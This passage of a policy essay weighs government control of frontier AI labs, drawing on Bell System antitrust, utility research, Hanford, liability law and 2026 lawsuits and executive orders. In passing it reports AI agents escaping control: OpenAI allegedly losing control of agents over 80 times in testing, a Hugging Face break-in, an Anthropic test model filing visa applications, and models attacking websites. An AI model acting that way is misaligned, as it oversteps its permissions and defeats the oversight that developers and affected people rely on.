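Watzinger and colleagues tested whether this helped other inventors. They matched 4,533 of the patents with 70,180 others from the same year and technical field that had been cited equally often before the lawsuit, then counted how often other companies' new patents cited each group. The two groups received similar numbers of citations until 1954, when Bell offered to license all its patents for reasonable royalties. From 1955, other companies cited the Bell patents more often than the comparison group. The gap closed around 1960, when the average Bell patent in the study expired.

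Over the first five years, citations from other companies rose by 17 percent. The increase was 32 percent among start-ups and individual inventors but only about 6 percent among large, old companies. Bell had previously charged royalties of 1 to 6 percent of sales. That doesn't sound prohibitive, so the difficulty of negotiating with Bell may have mattered as much as the price.

All of the gain in innovation appeared outside telecommunications. A company could use Bell's telephone patents for free, but Bell's local companies still bought from Western Electric and refused to connect rival telephones. A regulator that ordered a monopoly lab to publish its methods might get the same result. Outsiders could use the methods in medicine or robotics, but they would struggle to build a rival model if the lab also controlled the computers and the customers.

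The government broke up the Bell System in 1984. *The Breakup of the Bell System and its Impact on US Innovation* (Watzinger and Schnitzer, 2022) estimates that American telecommunications patents then rose by 19 percent compared with similar technologies. Patents by Bell's successor companies fell by 24 percent, but their number of top inventions did not fall. Inventors also worked on a wider range of technical approaches. These results are good evidence that the monopoly had been holding back capability, although many people had expected the breakup to ruin American research in the field.

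Patents are a poor measure of basic science, though, and competition seems to affect basic science differently. *Deregulation and R&D in Network Industries* (Jamasb and Pollitt, 2005) describes a study of 17 former telephone monopolies, mostly in Europe, that published fewer scientific papers and took out more patents as competition approached. The researchers who conducted the study took this as a sign that competition made the companies focus more on the short term. If AI labs respond the same way, ending a monopoly would speed up work on products but reduce published research.

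### Electricity research after competition

American utilities did some of their research together. After a blackout in the Northeast in the 1960s, Congress threatened to make them pay for research, and they set up the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI). The utilities served separate territories, so a company lost nothing when a utility in another state used the same research. Regulators usually let them pass the cost on to customers, according to the National Academies.

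In the 1990s, governments in America and Europe began to let electricity companies compete, and research spending fell sharply.

| Spending on research | Period | Change |
|---|---|---|
| American utilities | 1993–1998 | −33% |
| EPRI's budget | 1990s | −71% |
| Basic research by American electric and gas companies | 1995–1996 | −67% |
| European electricity companies | 1985–2004 | −72% |
| European national governments, on electricity | 1985–2004 | −59% |
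| European equipment makers | 1985–2004 | About 0 |

The American figures come from Cohen and Sanyal and from *Issues in Science and Technology*, and the European ones come from *Why and How to Subsidise Energy R+D* (Jamasb and Pollitt, 2015). *Powering Progress* (Sanyal and Cohen, 2009) estimates, using data for 1990 to 2000, that American utilities' research fell by a total of 78.6 percent after restructuring. Companies started cutting research as soon as they expected competition, before any customer could leave.

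Equipment makers kept spending on research because they could sell what they invented. A utility that helped pay for shared research now raised its own costs and gave the results to its competitors. It also could no longer count on customers to cover those costs, since they might switch to a supplier that did no research.

Breaking up large companies probably made this worse. One of the estimates that Jamasb and Pollitt collected separates a utility's in-house research from research it shared or paid others to do. In-house spending grew with company size to the power 0.87, and outside spending with size to the power 1.8. If that pattern holds when a company splits into n equal parts, the parts' combined spending on each type of research changes by a factor of n^(1−ε), where ε is the power for that type. Splitting a utility in two would then raise in-house spending by 9 percent and cut outside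 spending by 43 percent. Other studies give quite different values of ε, so the direction of these changes is more believable than their size.

Some of the lost research may have been wasteful. Jamasb and Pollitt found signs that the industry got more from each dollar it still spent, but they don't claim to know whether the earlier level of spending was right. The effect of competition is also uncertain. In their 2005 paper, Cohen and Sanyal found that the prospect of deregulation reduced research but competition, once it arrived, increased it. In their 2009 paper, which covers three more years, they found that both reduced it.

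The closest parallel to AI safety may be utilities' environmental research, because most of the benefit went to people who weren't paying for it. This research included studies of how burners form nitrogen oxides, which pollute the air. *Powering a Green Progress* (Sanyal, 2004) estimates that a 1 percent increase in overall market competition reduced environmental research by 1.1 percent.

### Is safety research a shared good?

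Suppose a $300 million research program would produce a method that saved each of five labs $100 million in expected losses. Together the labs would save $500 million, but a lab that paid for the program alone would lose $200 million. If all five shared the cost, each would pay $60 million and come out $40 million ahead. A merged national lab would also fund the research, since it would receive the whole $500 million benefit.

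Some safety research would be useful to every lab, but a lab that published it could not charge for it. Examples include methods for detecting whether a model is deceiving its developers and for testing whether it can help make a weapon. Other safety research already pays for itself because it prevents failures that customers notice. Utility regulation is most likely to help with the first kind, which is also the kind outsiders most need to read.

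A government could pay for research without creating a monopoly. In the late 1990s, an essay in Issues in Science and Technology proposed requiring every seller and carrier of electricity and gas to fund basic research. A charge of 0.033 cents per kilowatt-hour, less than half a percent of the average price of electricity, would have raised about $1 billion a year. Companies could choose which nonprofit research organization received their share. Since every competitor would pay, none would lose customers by contributing. If AI labs sold $200 billion of services a year, a half-percent levy would also raise $1 billion.

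As in a rate case, somebody would have to decide what counts as safety. The energy proposal would have set simple criteria in law. For AI, one criterion could be that researchers publish their results unless an independent reviewer finds a specific danger in publishing them.

Britain tried a narrower remedy. From 2005 its energy regulator let local electricity networks, which were still monopolies, charge customers for up to 90 percent of their spending on innovation, as long as the spending stayed below 1 percent of turnover. Jamasb and Pollitt (2015) show that network research recovered strongly from a very low level, while research by the privatized generating companies did not. The rule increased network research, but the networks mostly used the money to try out equipment that other companies had invented, and they produced almost no patents. A similar rule for AI would probably get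 labs to adopt known precautions, such as better isolation of test systems, sooner than it would produce a breakthrough in alignment.

### Hanford's spare tubes

A wartime program can go further than a utility commission and pay for almost anything. During the Second World War, the US Army hired the chemical company DuPont to design and build the plutonium reactors at Hanford, Washington, for the atomic bomb project. The government covered all of DuPont's costs and agreed to pay a profit of one dollar.

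Physicists at the University of Chicago had designed a reactor with 1,500 tubes for uranium fuel. DuPont's engineers were used to chemical plants that didn't perform as expected, and they insisted on room for another 504 tubes in case the reactor needed more fuel. Some of the physicists thought this was a waste of time and money.

The first reactor started up in late September 1944. Within hours its power began to fall, until the reaction stopped. The physicists worked out that the reaction was producing xenon-135, a gas that absorbs the neutrons needed to keep it going. One of them, John Wheeler, had worried that some product of the reaction might do this, but nobody had known how strongly xenon would absorb neutrons. Because DuPont had built the extra tubes, engineers could load enough fuel to overcome the effect. Otherwise they would have had to rebuild the reactor or run it at very low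 power.

DuPont could be cautious because adding a third more tubes cost it nothing. A private lab paying for its own reactor might well have trusted the physicists' calculations and left them out. But the spare tubes also protected plutonium production, the government's top priority. Hanford's managers were less willing to accept delays for safety, as the site's early releases of radioactive iodine showed. A crash program in AI would probably also spend freely on safety measures such as isolated data centers and duplicate security systems, but be reluctant to delay a training run for six months of alignment research.

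### What secrecy costs

The Army told workers on the atomic bomb project only what it thought they needed to know, and this sometimes kept safety findings from people who needed them. The physicist Richard Feynman later recalled that staff at a plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, which separated uranium for bombs, had not been told that water makes a nuclear chain reaction possible with much less uranium. They were planning to store the uranium in ways that could have started a chain reaction by accident. Feynman was sent from the Los Alamos laboratory to explain the danger, and the engineers redesigned the plant once they understood it.

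The legal form of control affects how easily a government could classify AI research. Under the executive order on classification, officials can classify information only if the government owns it, controls it, or had someone produce it. That would cover research at a national lab or under a military contract, but normally not research that a regulated private lab funds itself. A government that nationalized a lab could therefore increase safety research while sharply reducing the amount that anyone else could use.

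Private labs keep secrets too, as Anthropic did when it redacted METR's evidence. Some safety research should stay secret, since a paper that explains how to defeat a model's safeguards could help criminals before developers fix the flaw. But methods for making a model more honest or easier to inspect carry less risk, and a country gains if its rivals use them. In 1962 a Pentagon official, John McNaughton, publicly described the electronic locks that the United States was putting on its nuclear weapons, partly in the hope that the Soviet Union would install similar ones.

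Bell's experience with the transistor suggests that a decision to publish can matter a great deal. Bell showed the device to military officers a week before announcing it in June 1948, worried that they would classify it, but they didn't. In 1952, while the antitrust suit was pending, Bell invited engineers from dozens of paying licensees to spend several days learning how to make transistors. Gordon Moore, a founder of Intel, later credited the lawsuit and Bell's liberal licensing with helping start the American semiconductor industry, according to Watzinger and colleagues.

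The law could require a national AI lab to publish its safety methods by default. An official who wanted to withhold one would have to give written reasons to an independent reviewer within, say, 30 days. Other labs would still lack some of what they needed, because much of the skill in training a model never appears in papers.

### Would government control stifle innovation?

Adam Thierer, an analyst who favors free markets, thinks any form of government control would hurt innovation. In *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (R Street Institute, June 2026), he describes markets as a process of discovery in which companies try many ideas and customers reveal which ones work. He argues that officials choosing winners might never have picked some of today's leading AI companies, which were unknown a few years ago, and that companies would learn to please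 politicians instead of customers. His example of regulatory capture is the Civil Aeronautics Board, which set American airline routes and fares and protected the existing airlines so much that Congress abolished it.

The Bell studies support much of this argument as it applies to capability. Telephone innovation increased after the breakup, and the Defense Department's lobbying shows how a government that depends on a monopoly can come to protect it. But Thierer treats shareholdings, profit-sharing and outright ownership as versions of the same mistake, even though a government with a 5 percent stake wouldn't necessarily stop anyone from starting a rival lab.

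Public money has also produced a good deal of innovation. According to Issues in Science and Technology, the Pentagon's research agency basically created academic computer science through long-term grants to a few universities. Thierer could fairly reply that these grants went to several competing institutions whose researchers remained free to publish. The grants are therefore better evidence for public funding than for public control, and a levy for safety research would follow the same pattern.

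The argument's larger gap is that it treats faster innovation as good in itself. The discovery process Thierer admires could increase the danger if models become more capable before anyone learns to control them. Competition would have to produce safety methods at least as quickly as it produces more capable models. The electricity record gives little reason to expect that, since the benefits of safety research go mostly to people other than those who fund it.

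Thierer's worry about free speech seems stronger, and it also applies to safety research. He points out that the FCC's chairman has threatened broadcasters' licenses over news coverage the administration disliked. Officials with similar power over a lab could discourage it from publishing a study that embarrassed them, much as the Atomic Energy Commission hid its failed cooling tests.

### Would the researchers stay?

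In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, written after the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic in early 2026, jhallard makes a more practical objection. The writer, who has a few years' experience on the technical side of a frontier lab, argues that a government can seize a lab's computers and models, but that much of the lab's value is tacit knowledge, which people learn by experience and can't fully write down. There is no reliable recipe for a leading model. Researchers rely on judgment about which experiments to trust, and small teams work well together for reasons managers don't fully understand. Meta used enormous pay packages to hire stars from other labs and still had not caught up.

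These researchers can leave easily because California doesn't enforce agreements that bar employees from joining a competitor, and many of the best are already rich. In the essay's scenario, the government forces Anthropic to remove safeguards from a model. The staff comply but stop working late, and the job takes twice as long. Three or four important people resign within a month, probably starting with senior alignment researchers. Investors lose confidence, and the government rescues the company in return for board seats. This leaves the government in control of a lab that has fallen behind.

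If alignment researchers did leave first, safety would suffer long before capability. Suppose a lab has 900 capability researchers and 100 alignment researchers, and 50 people resign, 30 of them from the alignment team. The lab loses about 2 percent of its capability researchers and 30 percent of its alignment researchers. Officials who measured the lab by its test scores might not notice the damage to safety research.

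The scenario is invented and describes a hostile government forcing staff to do something they find wrong. Researchers might react differently to a takeover meant to slow a race that many of them fear. Hundreds of scientists joined the Manhattan Project because they believed in its purpose, and DuPont accepted a fee of one dollar. A government could also negotiate with senior staff before a takeover and promise them freedom to publish safety research, which would cost much less than matching private salaries.

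Departures may also harm a lab while helping everyone else. Gordon Teal left Bell Labs for Texas Instruments, and William Shockley left to start the California semiconductor company where Gordon Moore began his career in the industry. Alignment researchers who quit a national lab could take their skills to other labs and universities, unless secrecy rules barred them from using what they knew. Capability researchers could do the same, and might take dangerous methods to a less careful company or another country.

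jhallard raises the most serious counterargument in the same essay. Every frontier lab is trying to automate its own research. A lab that depends on 200 irreplaceable people can resist pressure because they might leave, but one run by 15 executives overseeing automated research would be more like an ordinary defense contractor. A government that waited could take control without losing the frontier. By then, resignations would also do less to restrain a reckless lab, whether its owners were private investors or the state.

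## Who answers for harm when the state is in control?

People harmed by a reckless private lab can sue it for damages, and state officials can ask a judge to fine it or order it to change how it works. These lawsuits depend on the lab having made its own decisions. When the government starts making them, the owners may no longer be liable, and the officials who gave the orders may not have to pay for the harm or even explain what they did.

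### A railroad worker's unpaid wages

In July 1918, seven months into federal control of the railroads, the Missouri Pacific dismissed a worker named Ault, who earned $2.50 a day. Under Arkansas law, a railroad that didn't pay a dismissed worker within seven days owed him a penalty of his daily wage for each day until it paid. Ault sued the company and won $50 in wages and a $390 penalty. The company appealed, arguing that the government had been running the railroad.

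The US Supreme Court accepted that argument in *Missouri Pacific Railroad Company et al. v. Ault* (1921). Federal officials had controlled the trains and the staff, so the company owed Ault nothing. People could still sue under the Federal Control Act, but the defendant was now the Director General of Railroads, and damages came out of receipts that belonged to the government. Ault could collect his wages from the government, but not the penalty. Justice Louis Brandeis wrote that the government had agreed to compensate people its railroads wronged but "did not undertake to punish itself". On the same day, in *Norfolk-Southern Railroad Company v. Owens* (1921), the Court excused another railroad company from a North Carolina penalty for a late delivery.

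The ruling confirmed that the owners bore none of the losses that arose under federal control, though victims could still recover what they had lost. It also removed the extra payment meant to make breaking the law unprofitable, which in Ault's case was nearly eight times the wages he was owed. Brandeis thought the Director General had found a better deterrent, an order to punish the individuals responsible for "willful and inexcusable violations". But McAdoo, the first Director General, had reported no such punishments for safety violations.

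Ault could sue the government because Congress had included a clause allowing it in the takeover law. If Congress took over a lab without a similar clause, victims would have to rely on the general law on suing the United States, which is less generous.

### Suing the government today

Since 1946 the Federal Tort Claims Act has let people sue the United States when federal employees injure them through negligence. The act doesn't cover "discretionary functions", meaning choices that involve policy judgment. In April 1947 a ship loaded with ammonium nitrate fertilizer blew up at Texas City, Texas, and killed nearly 600 people. The fertilizer came from government ordnance plants, under a program to revive farming abroad after the war. Victims argued that officials had been careless about how the plants bagged and labeled it. In 1953 the Supreme Court ruled that these were policy choices and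 the government owed nothing. Congress later paid about $17 million on claims of around $200 million.

An official who breaks a specific, binding rule isn't exercising judgment, so the exception doesn't apply. At a government lab, a decision to start a training run despite warnings about the model would probably count as a policy choice. But if an engineer broke a written rule by leaving a test system connected to the internet, victims could sue. This gives agencies a reason to keep their safety rules vague.

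Other limits could matter more for AI. The Act doesn't allow strict liability, under which a manufacturer pays for harm from a defective product even if the manufacturer was careful. It also rules out punitive damages and most claims that officials deceived someone. It excludes injuries suffered abroad, so the owners of the Australian websites attacked in the summer of 2026 could not have sued under it if a federal agency had been training the models. When victims win, the money usually comes from a general treasury fund, so the agency that caused the harm may lose nothing from its own budget.

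### Contractors that follow instructions

If a lab stays private and works for the government, its protection from liability depends on how closely officials direct the work. David Boyle, a Marine helicopter copilot, survived a crash off Virginia in 1983 but drowned because he couldn't get out. His father sued the manufacturer, arguing in part that the escape hatch was defective because it opened outward, against the water pressure. A jury awarded $725,000.

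In *Boyle v. United Technologies Corp.* (1988), the Supreme Court held that a company is not liable for design defects in military equipment if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the company warned the government of any dangers that only the company knew about. The Court reasoned that manufacturers facing such liability would raise their prices or refuse to build what the government had specified.

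Most AI contracts would fail the first condition. The Court gave the example of an officer who orders stock helicopters by model number without choosing which way the hatch opens. A department that buys access to an existing AI model is in much the same position. Even a detailed contract can't specify how a model will respond to every request, because that behavior comes from training. An order to remove a particular safeguard might be precise enough, though. A lab that obeyed it and gave a full warning could have a good defense, leaving it with almost none of the resulting loss. The warning requirement encourages labs to tell officials about known dangers, but not to look for new ones.

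The Court limited this defense in April 2026. *Hencely v. Fluor Corp* (2026) concerned a contractor at an American base in Afghanistan whose worker, a Taliban operative, had built a suicide bomb with tools from the base. The army found that the company had failed to supervise the worker as its contract required. The Court voted six to three to let an injured soldier's suit go ahead, because *Boyle* protects a contractor only for doing what the government told it to. The dissenters thought such suits would interfere with the government's ability to fight wars. Congress could still pass a law that protects contractors more broadly, as it did for companies involved in testing atomic weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Says Negligence Suits Against Military Contractor* (2026).

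After *Hencely*, a lab working for the Pentagon would still be liable for careless security that its contract didn't require. It would also have to defend itself in court. Bloomberg Government's *Justices Nix Fast Appeal in GEO $1-Per-Day Forced Labor Case* reports that the Supreme Court ruled in February 2026, in a case about a private immigration detention company, that contractors may have a defense to liability but are not immune from being sued. That helps the public even when the contractor wins, because a lawsuit can reveal internal documents.

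### The shield in the Defense Production Act

The text of the DPA gives wider protection to a company that obeys a compulsion order. Under the U.S. Code's *Liability for compliance with invalid regulations*, nobody owes damages or penalties for anything "resulting directly or indirectly from compliance" with an order, even an invalid one. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* notes that most of the Act needs periodic renewal but this section has no expiry date. A lab that had retrained a model under orders could argue that every later accident involving the model resulted "indirectly" from the order. If courts agreed, the lab would bear almost none of the loss.

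It is unclear whether the Defense Production Act (DPA) would protect a lab from liability for harm caused by work the government ordered. The chemical companies that made Agent Orange, a herbicide used in the Vietnam War, produced it under DPA orders, but they paid $180 million in 1984 to settle veterans' claims. Two of them asked the government to reimburse their share. The Supreme Court ruled against them in 1996, explaining that the Act gives companies a defense but doesn't require the government to reimburse them if that defense fails. A lab under similar orders couldn't be sure of its protection either, so it would still have some reason to be careful.

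Victims could be worse off under the Defense Production Act (DPA) than they were under federal control of the railroads. The Federal Control Act let them sue the government instead of the company, but the DPA shields the company from liability without designating another defendant.

### A limit on liability

Congress made a different bargain with the nuclear industry in the Price–Anderson Act of 1957. Companies would not build reactors if a single accident could bankrupt them, and insurers would cover only part of the risk. Today each large reactor has about $500 million in private insurance. If an accident costs more, the owners of all the country's large reactors contribute up to about $166 million per reactor, which brings the total to roughly $16 billion. Congress decides how to handle any damage beyond that. In a severe accident the companies also give up most of their legal defenses,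 so victims don't have to prove negligence.

Suppose a reactor accident caused $200 billion of damage, roughly the official estimates for the Fukushima disaster in Japan. The insurance and the shared fund would cover about 8 percent of that. The owner of the damaged reactor would contribute $166 million, less than a tenth of one percent. But it would also lose a plant worth billions of dollars, which gives it a strong reason to prevent accidents. A lab whose model attacked other people's networks would probably keep its computers and so lack that incentive.

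In the spending model's trillion-dollar disaster, a $16 billion limit would reduce liability to 1.6 percent of the loss. If the competing lab in that example had nothing else at stake, it would spend nothing on safety. A limit could still help victims of a smaller company if it came with compulsory insurance and a shared fund. A lab with $5 billion in assets can't pay $16 billion whatever a court orders, so the insurance and fund might provide more money than unlimited liability would.

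The Price-Anderson Act is more lenient toward contractors that run nuclear weapons plants than toward commercial reactor operators, because the federal government covers the contractors' liability. In 1988 Congress let the Energy Department fine these contractors for safety violations, which restored some of the deterrent that the coverage had removed. A contractor running a national AI lab would need to face similar fines if the government promised to pay its legal claims.

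### Which lawsuits would survive?

OpenAI, a private company, faced suits from at least ten states by late 2026. Florida sued in June for negligence, strict liability and public nuisance, among other claims. It named Sam Altman personally and asked for up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). In October, eight more states sued, accusing the company of endangering children and misleading consumers about ChatGPT's safety. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports that some of them want courts to restrict self-improving models until OpenAI can show they are aligned with human values.

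Such suits can be expensive. Eight states sued OpenAI after an $18 billion settlement by Meta over children's safety (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). OpenAI also faces private claims such as *Carrier v. OpenAI* (2026), which alleges defective design, failure to warn and wrongful death.

California's suit, filed on November 16, focuses most on how labs train and test models. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, calls OpenAI a public nuisance and wants a judge to order it to change its practices and give up any profits from them (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Bonta alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, then answered subpoenas with little beyond public material and redacted messages (Smalley, 2026, *California sues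 OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). OpenAI responds that it has published detailed reports on the Hugging Face break-in and that the state is singling it out for a problem every major lab has found.

California is also asking for $2,500 per violation. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation, the penalty would be $200,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. If a court instead counted each of a million misled customers as a violation, the penalty would be $2.5 billion. Since the amount is uncertain, an order to change how OpenAI tests its models may matter more.

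No court has decided how federal control would affect claims like these against a lab, but the existing rules suggest the following results.

| Claim | Private lab obeying a precise federal order | Lab run by the government |
|---|---|---|
| Damages for a break-in during testing | Blocked if the order required the dangerous step | Only against the United States, and not for policy choices |
| A death blamed on a defective chatbot | Can proceed unless the order dictated the defect | Only for negligence, and without a jury |
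| State penalties for misleading consumers | Can proceed unless the order required the false statement | Blocked unless Congress consents |
| A state court order to stop training a model | Blocked if it conflicts with the federal order | Blocked |

A lab's defense would depend largely on exactly what officials had ordered. California alleges that OpenAI removes safeguards when it trains and tests models, and that it tested dangerous models in a flawed environment. If the Pentagon had ordered a test without safeguards, OpenAI might have a defense to the first allegation. It would still have to answer the second unless officials had also chosen the environment.

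Secrecy could defeat a claim that the law allows. In 1948 a B-29 bomber crashed in Georgia while testing secret equipment. Three widows sued, and the Air Force refused to hand over its accident report, saying it would reveal military secrets. The Supreme Court upheld the refusal in 1953 without reading the report. The report became public about half a century later. It described maintenance failures and contained little about the equipment. A judge asked to examine a classified training run could face the same problem.

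### Is the government already licensing models?

If courts can't hold officials to account, Congress and voters have to, and for that they need to know what officials decided. President Trump's Executive Order 14409, signed on June 2, 2026, made those decisions hard to know from the start. It asked labs to give the government 30 days to examine powerful new models before sharing them with other "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. Security agencies were to develop a classified test of cyberattack skills to decide which models the arrangement covered. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that major developers could decline to take part and that 30 days might not be long enough to find the risks.

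Three days later, Trump told national security agencies to make the most advanced models widely available to their staff, so some of the agencies that would examine new models also had a reason to want them quickly.

Officials reportedly finished the detailed framework in early August but did not publish it. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, by Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a liberal research group, argues that the result is licensing without a statute. Conner points out that, by its express terms, the June order created no mandatory license. Within two weeks of the order, the government had forced Anthropic's models offline. Two weeks after that, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request and released it widely only after officials approved. Conner thinks no lab could treat such a request as optional after what happened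 to Anthropic.

Conner also worries about favoritism. Under secret rules, an administration could hypothetically give one party's national committee early access to a model before an election, or delay a lab that competed with a company in which the president's family had invested. Conner accepts that the government may sometimes need to restrict a model, but outsiders couldn't easily detect favoritism while the rules remained secret. In October, Conner noted in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) that the public still didn't know which models the framework covered or who was allowed to read it.

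The administration describes the reviews as voluntary. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* that the Commerce Department manages them and that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all taken part. Scott Kupor, one of the officials in charge of AI policy, argues that fixed rules would soon be out of date and have unintended consequences. Kupor and others expect outside audits and reports to company boards to restrain the labs because both have implications under securities law.

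Kupor is right that detailed rules would become outdated, but Congress could create a lasting procedure without writing the technical tests into law. Securities law is a poor substitute for safety rules because it mainly protects investors from deception. A lab that told its investors about a danger to outsiders could still go ahead. A nationalized lab would have no private investors for securities law to protect.

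The reviews are voluntary on paper, but Conner's description seems closer to what happened with GPT-5.6. One company's cooperation doesn't show what officials would do to a lab that refused. The informal system has an advantage for victims, because officials who allow a release have not specified the model's design, so the lab probably remains fully liable. But a lab that agrees to a private request has no order to challenge in court, and people who think a release is dangerous may never learn that officials considered it.

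### The Super Intelligence Force

In the fall of 2026, Trump put four officials in charge of the Super Intelligence Force, a task force on advanced AI. It adopted its charter at a meeting on October 15, giving it 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to work out how the government should handle the technology. At that meeting it commissioned a report on the risks but did not discuss new laws or rules, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). Its first case involved an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. The task force's leaders warned all labs that they would not tolerate labs reporting incidents late or failing to correct them.

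Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official and one of the four leaders, is responsible for building the reporting system. Rasser recounts that during the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, Michael publicly called Amodei "a liar" with "a god-complex". Anthropic might therefore hesitate to report a failure to him promptly. Michael's department also buys AI models, so it has its own interest in how the government treats their makers. An office that awards no contracts would be a better place to send such reports.

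### How a power company bought a law

Regulatory capture happens when a regulator comes to serve the firms it regulates. The risk persists because a company may gain a fortune from one decision, while each member of the public loses too little to fight it.

FirstEnergy, an Ohio power company, wanted customers to subsidize two unprofitable nuclear plants owned by a subsidiary. The company and its affiliates secretly paid about $60 million in bribes to a political group controlled by Larry Householder, who became speaker of the Ohio House. In 2019 the legislature passed a rescue worth about $1.3 billion. A household would have paid 85 cents a month toward the nuclear subsidy.

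FirstEnergy also admitted paying $4.3 million to a company controlled by Sam Randazzo shortly before he became chairman of Ohio's utility commission. Randazzo denied the charges against him and died before trial. A judge sentenced Householder to 20 years in prison in 2023. FirstEnergy paid a $230 million penalty, and the legislature repealed the nuclear subsidy.

Most regulatory capture involves no crime. Regulators depend on companies for information, hear from them far more often than from the public, and may hope to work for them later. The same would apply to AI, where many leading experts work for the labs and more money is at stake. A decision that raised the value of a $1.4 trillion lab by a tenth of one percent would be worth more than the Ohio rescue.

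Ohio's politicians also had no control over the federal prosecutors who exposed the scheme. If a president's appointees sold favors to an AI lab, federal prosecutors would have to investigate the administration they worked for. State prosecutors could provide an outside check, unless Congress removed their authority over the labs.

### Giving the public a way to object

Opponents of a federal AI agency often predict that the labs would capture it. Rasser replies that capture is already possible without one, because in June one company's unverified claims led the government to shut down another company's models. Rasser's proposed agency would follow the same process for every frontier developer and have enough money and staff to test such claims itself. It would also work toward getting allied governments to accept one another's reviews.

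A statute alone would not prevent capture. Ohio's commission was captured despite having a statute, public hearings and a right of appeal. The Supreme Court has also expanded presidents' power to dismiss agency heads, so Congress might be unable to protect an AI regulator from the White House. Conner would therefore add mandatory disclosure, court review and perhaps a way for Congress to overrule a decision.

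Court review would have to be fast to be useful. An emergency order could take effect immediately but expire after ten days unless the agency persuaded a judge to extend it. Under that rule, the Commerce Department would have had to defend its restrictions on Fable 5 by June 22, eight days before public access returned.

People outside the labs should also be able to appeal. If only labs can appeal, an agency will often end up in court over its refusals and could avoid this by approving everything. The 1972 public hearings on reactor cooling exposed doubts among the government's own experts because outsiders were allowed to question them.

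The agency could publish its reasons for each decision, leaving out details that would help an attacker. Anyone could then check whether it treated labs with similar test results alike. After an accident, though, the agency might be reluctant to publish evidence of its own mistakes, so a separate body should investigate.

American transportation already has such a body, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). In the 1970s Congress separated it from the Department of Transportation, whose decisions it might have to criticize. Its report on the San Bruno explosion blamed state and federal regulators as well as PG&E. The board can't fine anyone, and lawyers can't use its conclusions about the cause of an accident as evidence in a damages suit. These limits may make witnesses more willing to talk.

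A similar board for AI would need the power to demand records. OpenAI commissioned an independent report on the Hugging Face break-in, but California says the company withheld details of other incidents. The board should also have authority over government labs, unlike the NTSB, which usually leaves military accidents to the armed forces. Its findings might still have few consequences for the people at fault, as happened after Aberfan. The responsible official should therefore have to respond publicly to each recommendation, as the energy secretary must for the nuclear weapons plants.

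Employees may know about a danger before it causes an accident. A 2025 California law protects some lab employees who report catastrophic risks, but it might not apply after a federal takeover. Federal employees have their own whistleblower law, but the board with the final say in their cases had too few members to issue decisions between January 2017 and March 2022. Staff at a national lab would probably also need security clearances. Courts rarely review clearance revocations, so a manager could use one to remove a critic without admitting why.

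Congress could let these employees take classified concerns directly to the accident investigators, some of whom would need clearances too. If the lab then revoked an employee's clearance, a judge could examine the reasons in private before the employee lost the job.
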